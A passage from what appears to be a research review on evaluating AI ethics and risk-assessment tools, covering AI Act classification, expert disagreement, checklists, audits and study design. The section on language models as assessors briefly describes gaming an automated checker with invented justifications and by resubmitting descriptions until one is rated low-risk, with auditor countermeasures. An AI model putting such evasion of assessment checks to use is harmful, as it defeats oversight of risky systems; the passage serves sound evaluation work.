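
The measures differ, so the table is not a strict ranking. Still, people agreed fairly well about what a document contained and poorly about how good or harmful something was. The *Farsight* results are the most worrying for scoring models that combine ratings of likelihood and severity, such as the FRIA method. The *Farsight* raters judged written descriptions of harms and did not carry out a full assessment, so specialists with better evidence might agree more.

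Disagreements about evidence are easier to fix than disagreements about values. The two security assessors gave identical scores to 60% of the controls and differed mostly where a document described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. A rule about what counts as evidence would settle many such cases. The mental health experts disagreed systematically because they had different views of what an AI system should do for a person in distress. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. More detailed instructions could make such experts consistent only if the instructions were based on one of their views, and averaging their scores might produce a number that none of them would defend.

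### Classifying real systems

Some researchers have tried to classify large numbers of real systems under the AI Act. Their results show how often people could not decide, but do not measure agreement. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% of 106 systems used in companies as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left 40% unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Some of the unclear cases were in employment. The collection had grown to 641 systems by September 2024, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024).

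appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026, examined 628 German start-ups and could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, about a quarter had at least one high-risk use. The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law has become clearer, since the samples, methods and legal texts were different. Small details could still decide a case. Software that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers might be low-risk, for example, but could become high-risk if it used the characteristics of individual employees.

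Companies' own staff also find the categories difficult. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company classified AI systems with a web tool. Researchers watched the first 11, several of whom answered questions about their system's intended use by considering how someone might misuse it, and so often chose the wrong class. Only half of those who later answered a survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone. Of the 67 people who then used the tool unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Each person brought a different system, so the study cannot show whether two people would put the same system in the same class.

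### Does the ranking influence the decision?

The high-risk shares in these exercises may be too high, because neither study took account of an exception in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. A system in an Annex III area, such as recruitment, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception covers four kinds of task:

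| Task | A hiring tool that might qualify | The employer's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converts applications to one file format | Compares people |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Corrects the grammar in a recruiter's letter | Comes before the recruiter's work |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Flags a recruiter who has become unusually strict | Comes before the decision |
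| Preparing for an assessment | Translates applications | Possibly |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added paragraphs on product safety to Article 6 but left this exception unchanged. A provider that relies on the exception must still register the system in an EU database, but has to supply less information than before.

The order of the employer's ranking can matter even if recruiters intend to read all 2,000 applications and make up their own minds, because those who start at the top may be tired or have filled their posts by the time they reach the bottom. This weakens the employer's best argument, which is that the ranking merely prepares for the recruiters' assessment.

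However, the employer cannot make this argument, because a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work. Ranking applicants by their predicted suitability fits that description, regardless of how much recruiters rely on the list.

The case becomes much harder if the system writes a five-line summary of each application instead of ranking applicants. One assessor could call this preparation, since recruiters still compare the applicants. Another could object that a recruiter with 2,000 applications will read only the summaries, so an applicant could miss out on an interview because the summary left out the reason for a career break. They might also disagree about whether picking out a person's strengths counts as evaluating them.

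The employer could collect evidence by giving some recruiters the summaries and others the full applications, then comparing their choices. But the Act sets no threshold for a "material" difference, and the provider has to classify the system before putting it into service. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). The provider makes the initial judgement about its own system. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls this a deliberate choice to reduce administrative work, though one that "significantly raises the stakes for providers".

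### Who counts as an expert

In the study by Hanif and colleagues, lawyers working without the tree agreed considerably more than other participants on the obvious cases, but hardly more on the difficult ones. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that reliable classification needs both lawyers and technical specialists, because the class can depend on product details that only engineers know.

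People do not always ask for help when they need it. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, only 6 of the 67 unobserved users opened the contact details for an expert, although having an expert available got the highest rating in the survey afterwards. Someone who misunderstands a question may not realise they need help.

Rejected applicants have another kind of expertise. They may know nothing about the ranking model, but they can tell an assessor why they had gaps in their careers or how a rejection affected them. ALTAI recommends involving affected people. The AI Act's recitals encourage deployers to do so in a FRIA where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it.

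Some ways of involving affected people give them more influence than others. The employer could interview applicants, which would provide information but leave every decision to the team. It could give applicants' representatives places on the team, so that they help choose the definition of fairness. It could also require their agreement before accepting the remaining risk. Only the last two give applicants a say in the judgements that matter most. Choosing representatives is difficult, since the women who reply to an invitation may differ from those who have given up on the employer, and successful applicants may want different things from unsuccessful ones.

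### Working with disagreement

Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for organising expert disagreement. The assessors first agree on the scope, check for conflicts of interest and form a team from several disciplines. The team works through realistic scenarios of how people will use the system. Its members describe the problems they see in their own words, and only then match them to the EU expert group's seven requirements. They look for evidence behind the developers' claims and identify conflicts between values. Finally, they recommend how to handle each conflict, which may include accepting a trade-off and explaining why. Zicari and colleagues have applied the method to a system designed to detect signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls in Copenhagen.

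At the employer, a lawyer might focus on the 0.70, while a recruiter might worry that staff no longer read applications. A privacy specialist might object to collecting applicants' sex at all. A score would combine these concerns, but a Z-Inspection report would describe the conflict between measuring fairness and protecting privacy, so an auditor could see how the team resolved it. The method takes a lot of expert time, and a different team could find different conflicts.

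The training framework in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* is meant to improve people's judgement before they assess real systems. Groups apply its checklist to a realistic case, such as a self-driving taxi that blocks an ambulance. They then match each issue to one of the seven requirements and choose measures from a long list. Trainers usually allow only eight measures, because participants would otherwise select dozens without having to decide what matters most. The groups then discuss where one measure undermines another.

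In 11 pilot sessions with more than 400 people, participants' backgrounds affected what they noticed. Lawyers tended to start with privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with technical robustness. Civil society representatives and policymakers often began with discrimination and well-being. An organisation's choice of assessors therefore influences which problems they find.

Some groups agreed after comparing their reasons and others did not. The framework's designers advise trainers to accept disagreement and focus on the quality of the arguments. They collected feedback informally and did not measure what participants learned, so the pilots do not show that the training makes people better assessors.

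### Language models as assessors

Developers have also built language models into tools that draft answers to checklists. Jinnath and Zhao describe ConfReady, a 2025 tool that finds relevant passages in a research paper and helps its authors complete the NLP checklist. The tool's developers released 1,975 checklist responses, but their analysis focused on the length of the responses rather than their content.

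Goldberg and colleagues tested a tool for checking authors' checklist answers at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and a language model compared their answers with the text and suggested improvements. More than 70% of the authors surveyed found the tool useful. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. The researchers also tried to game the tool and found that invented justifications could raise its scores. This is a serious weakness if the tool is used to check honesty, but it matters less if authors only want advice.

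Models have done fairly well at classifying systems under the AI Act. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model's classifications matched those of two of the researchers for 85% of 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. But a model had also written the descriptions of those uses, and real descriptions are often messier. The model tested in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble separating the two lowest classes, where the choice of keywords could change the result.

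The appliedAI Institute for Europe had five models vote on each use of AI and reported that the result matched the final human label for 89.6% of the start-ups. Most of the errors were low-risk start-ups classified as high-risk. The two human reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own and may have deferred to it, so the figure probably overstates independent agreement. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

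*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used a better test, in which two people graded a sample of AI responses without seeing the models' grades. The models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, which is a good result for tasks on which people agree. But if human assessors agree as little as those who rated the severity of harms in *Farsight*, a model could match that level of agreement and still be of little use.

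An automated assessor is also easier to game. The employer could write 20 descriptions of its ranking system, run them all through the model and submit the one that was rated low-risk. A human assessor would soon notice the repeated attempts. An auditor could ask for a log of every run, or write a new description from the system's own records and check whether the rating stays the same.

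## Does using these tools change how AI systems are built?

A team can complete an ethics assessment carefully and still launch the system it had always planned to launch. Researchers who want to know whether a tool makes a difference can measure four things:

| What researchers measure | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did the team complete the checklist? |
| Usability | Did the team understand the questions and find them easy to work with? |
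| Changed decisions | Did the team retrain, restrict or withdraw the system because of the checklist? |
| Reduced harm | Did more qualified women get a fair chance at a job? |

A checklist may rarely help anyone even if each step usually succeeds, because all the steps have to succeed. Suppose 70% of teams complete a checklist properly, 70% of those notice the gap between men and women, 70% of those change the system, and 70% of the changes help qualified women. The checklist then helps qualified women at only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the employers.

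Most of the evidence concerns adoption and usability. The EMNLP 2025 forms show how carefully authors filled in a checklist. The researchers who compared tools in Montréal and on Portuguese language models mainly recorded time, reports and opinions. None of these studies checked whether a team built anything differently.

### Adoption and awareness

For *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The latest papers date from August 2025.

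In studies from before about 2022, many practitioners had never heard of fairness toolkits, the software packages that measure bias. Those who did test for fairness often did so because one colleague cared about it or somebody outside had complained. In more recent studies, some companies employ specialists, run routine fairness tests and make internal checklists compulsory. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

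That follow-up is better evidence of a trend than most of the reviewed papers, because other researchers usually spoke to different people each time. A researcher who interviews fairness specialists in 2024 will hear about fairness testing but can't tell how many companies do it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are critical of the industry. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, more than 120 report that companies give other work priority, and over 100 describe tools that are too general for the task.

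Using a toolkit without the expertise it requires can make things worse. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, and others who ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to defend their model. In regulated fields, including human resources, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone qualified to do it. If the employer adopted a toolkit in this way, it could keep the same ranking and only make its defence of that ranking look better.

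Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments, in which researchers compare similar people with and without a tool. An interviewee can explain why a team skipped a test, but without a comparison it is hard to know what the team would have done if it hadn't had the tool.

### How developers evaluate their tools

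In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,313 papers from two search engines, added the tools listed in five earlier reviews, and kept 226 tools that came with concrete instructions. The creators of only 82 of these tools (36.3%) mentioned any check of usability or effectiveness.

This figure counts even a hypothetical case study as a check. But it may miss tests that other people ran later, since Kuehnert and colleagues looked for checks that the creators had made before publishing. An untested tool may still work well, but an employer choosing among the 226 would have no evidence either way for most of them.

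Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined what such checks consist of. They found 243 tools in late 2022, removed those that were unavailable, too abstract or too narrow, and selected 27 to cover a wide range. They then read 37 publications about the 27 tools. They distinguish three properties that people often confuse:

- **Usability:** how easily the intended users can work with the tool
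- **Efficacy:** whether it can produce the desired result under ideal conditions
- **Effectiveness:** whether it does so in ordinary use

Most of the publications in Berman and colleagues' sample dealt with usability. Only four discussed effectiveness directly, and their evidence included a classroom trial and a series of pilot workshops. Seven offered worked examples, which show what a tool does but not what happens when a busy team uses it. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so these counts describe only their sample, though the larger review by Kuehnert and colleagues gives a similar impression.

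A good usability result can even count against a tool. Tool developers tend to ask whether practitioners can fit a tool into their usual routine, but many tools exist because that routine produces unfair systems. If a checklist required the employer's team to spend a week interviewing rejected applicants, the team would probably find this inconvenient, though it might be the most useful item on the list.

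Evaluators also tend to watch one person using a tool alone. In one study, they told each participant to act as the team's decision-maker and review a colleague's analysis in a prepared file. This setup leaves out pressure from managers to meet a launch date. A practitioner who finds a toolkit easy to use in a laboratory may never get permission to spend time on it at work.

### Do people notice more problems?

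Deng and colleagues do not name the two controlled experiments in their collection. One may be a study first reported in Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). The study tested datasheets, which resemble checklists that someone else has already completed and answer a standard set of questions about where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it.

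Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working on an invented project for a chain of jewellery shops. The shops wanted software to recognise the faces of repeat offenders and detect "suspicious behavior". Boyd planted several ethical problems in the materials. For instance, about 71% of the sample images showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, so a system trained on similar data might work badly for everyone else.

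The engineers who had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one, and they relied on it heavily when working out what the issues involved. This is encouraging evidence that datasheets help, but it comes from one-hour sessions with a small group that included eight students. The sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd may have made racial bias unusually easy to think of. The engineers also had no product to ship, so the experiment could not show whether noticing a problem would have led them to delay a release.

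Farsight prompts people to consider harms while they design an AI application. Its developers similarly reported that participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool, but this too does not show that the products changed.

### The experiment on a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision-making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, an experiment that measured decisions in hypothetical situations. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

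Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The dilemmas came from online forums for programmers, an earlier study of business students, and two scandals, including "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an official test.

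McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, for students or professionals. The result held when they counted only students who had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that linked to it. One of the researchers told NC State (2018) that they were "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions, which does not rule out that it has one.

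The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but could have missed a modest one, because the groups were small. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a gap on a single vignette has to reach about 19 percentage points to stand out from chance, if opinion is evenly divided. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not. This gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 vignettes, since one or two large gaps can easily arise by chance in that many comparisons.

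Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. Only 11% of professionals in the control group said they would copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home, compared with 10% of those who saw the code of ethics. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder to behave well. A comparison with no reminder might have produced a different result.

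People's answers about a hypothetical dilemma are weak evidence of what they do at work, where refusing may have consequences for them. If anything, this makes the null result more discouraging. Agreeing with a code carries no risk in a questionnaire, so its influence should be easier to find there than at work.

A side result suggests that cases may influence people more than principles do. Nineteen students recognised the Dieselgate story, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were more willing to build it (*p* = 0.013). However, the researchers did not control who knew about Dieselgate, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

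### Surgical checklists

Medicine has much better evidence on checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through the list aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals after the province had encouraged all of them to use one. Its figures are adjusted for differences between patients.

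| | Eight hospitals: before | After | Ontario: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

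Several factors may explain the difference. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist and trained staff to use it. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used theirs, and nearly all reported very high rates. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed there because staff had not really used it. The high reported rates don't rule this out, because a nurse can tick all 19 boxes after the operation.

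Ontario also had less room for improvement, because fewer patients were dying there to begin with, and three months may have been too short for new habits to form. The first study may have exaggerated the benefit, since it had no control group. Other improvements, or staff knowing that researchers were watching, could explain some of the fall in deaths.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) addressed that objection in a later trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can prevent harm when teams actually use it, and that reported compliance is a poor sign of whether they do.

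Surgical checklists are only partly comparable to AI checklists. Many surgical items, like those on a pilot's checklist, remind people of steps already known to work, such as giving antibiotics before the incision. No such list exists for fairness. Surgical teams also repeat similar operations many times, and hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone has filled in a checklist, whereas an applicant who loses a fair chance at a job usually never finds out.

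### When the assessment became law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

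The audit produces figures like the invented employer's ratio of 0.70. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer in New York could publish that ratio and keep using the system, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit also does not cover age, so it would not detect that a system disadvantaged older women in particular.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for signs of compliance with the law. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that the students could find.

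The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have concluded that its recruiters have enough discretion, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Employers with poor results have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, because a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue. The few published audits may therefore show better results than average.

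*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

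Enforcement based on complaints is badly suited to this kind of harm, since applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. The findings show that adoption and enforcement were weak, but not whether a well-enforced audit would have led employers to change their systems. Neither group of investigators measured whether women or ethnic minorities got more jobs.

A company can also comply in full and change very little. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman, a legal scholar who studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. When the law's requirements were vague, companies set up procedures and personnel offices, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even where underlying practices stayed the same. The same could happen with AI ethics. But many of the studies in the review found that the prospect of regulation alone led companies to write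 policies and hire specialists, and the specialists may matter more than the policies.

### What gives ethics staff influence

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies, and described three main obstacles. Companies organised work around product launches, so a concern that might delay one was unwelcome. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on to persuade product teams. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

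The wider collection of studies suggests what helps. Deng and colleagues list four arguments or changes that have won support for ethics work:

- making the work quicker and easier
- appealing to long-term profit and reputation
- pointing to demand from customers or users
- pointing to current or expected regulation

Customer demand and legal risk are probably the most dependable incentives for the employer's team. If the team sold its ranking software to other firms, a customer who asked for selection rates before signing a contract would give the sales department its own reason to want them. Legal risk works similarly at companies that already have lawyers with the power to object. Appeals to reputation are less reliable because, as several researchers in the collection warn, a company can often protect its reputation by publicising a fairness tool without acting on the results.

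The first argument conflicts with a point made by Berman and colleagues. A tool that succeeds because it takes little work may not change a team's habits. One way to reconcile the two is to make the assessment count in a decision the company already makes, such as the final approval of a launch. The team would not need another meeting, but the product could not launch until somebody had dealt with the 0.70. Deng and colleagues recommend something similar, along with named people who are responsible for the outcome and a clear way to raise concerns. Some companies also consider good documentation when they judge employees' performance, which gives staff a reason to maintain it.

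Interviews are a good way to discover such obstacles, because people who lost an argument usually know why. But interviews don't measure influence well, because an ethics specialist may take credit for a change that would have happened anyway, and those who achieved least may have left before anyone could interview them.

### Ontologies and scoring models

The available evidence on structured models concerns uptake. Researchers have reused AIRO, and Canadian departments have published their completed questionnaires. Neither fact shows that the models changed how systems are built, because a researcher can reuse an ontology without any company changing a system, and a department can publish a score for a system it had already finished designing. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Berman and colleagues describe a field study in which an ontology or a scoring model led a team to build something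 different.

Canada's questionnaire could, in principle, support a better study, because extra duties, such as having a person make the final decision, apply once a system's score reaches a fixed threshold. Systems just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be similar, so if people fared better under those just above it, the extra duties would be a likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would need many systems close to a threshold, and it would fail if departments adjusted their answers to stay below one. It would also test the effect of the duties rather than the effect of the questionnaire that assigns them.

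### A study that could detect an effect

Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, which sets out step by step how using a tool is supposed to produce the result. For the employer's checklist, the team uses it properly, notices the gap, changes the system, and so gives more qualified women a fair chance. Researchers can then measure each step separately:

| Step | What researchers could record |
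|---|---|
| The team uses the checklist | Observed meetings, not just completed forms |
| It notices the gap | Test results and minutes from before the launch |
| It changes the system | Differences between the planned version and the released one |
| Harm falls | Interview rates for qualified men and women, with independent recruiters judging who is qualified |

Researchers have to take the last measure from hiring records rather than from the checklist. Otherwise, teams that write better answers will appear to have built better systems. The independent recruiters should not know which employers used the checklist. Researchers should count the qualified women who get interviews as well as compare the rates.

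To show that the checklist caused any difference, researchers would need to randomly assign whole companies either to use it or to spend the same amount of time discussing their systems without a checklist. If the second group held no discussions, a good result might only mean that meetings help. Assigning individual employees wouldn't work because colleagues share documents. The designers would also have to keep the checklist unchanged until the study ended, which is unusual for tools of this kind.

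In a study of these tools, the number of teams matters more than the number of applicants, because everyone who applies to one employer depends on the same few decisions. If 20% of teams would make a substantial change to their system without a checklist and 40% would with one, a study would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The interview studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues had an average of 27 participants.

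A third group of 80 could use the same checklist and also appoint someone with the authority to delay a launch. If only this group changed its systems, the checklist would work only when someone had that authority. If the third group did no better than the second, ethics staff would have less reason to seek that authority.

Few researchers could recruit 240 companies, but a regulator or a large software supplier might. If withholding the tool from anyone seemed unfair, every company could eventually receive it, in random order, as the surgical specialties did in Norway. The European Commission could do something similar with the organisations that volunteer to test its draft FRIA template, giving it to half of them first and comparing their systems with the other half's. Volunteers are probably keener than most organisations, so the result might overstate what the template would achieve once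 it became compulsory, as the results from the eight hospitals may have done for surgery.
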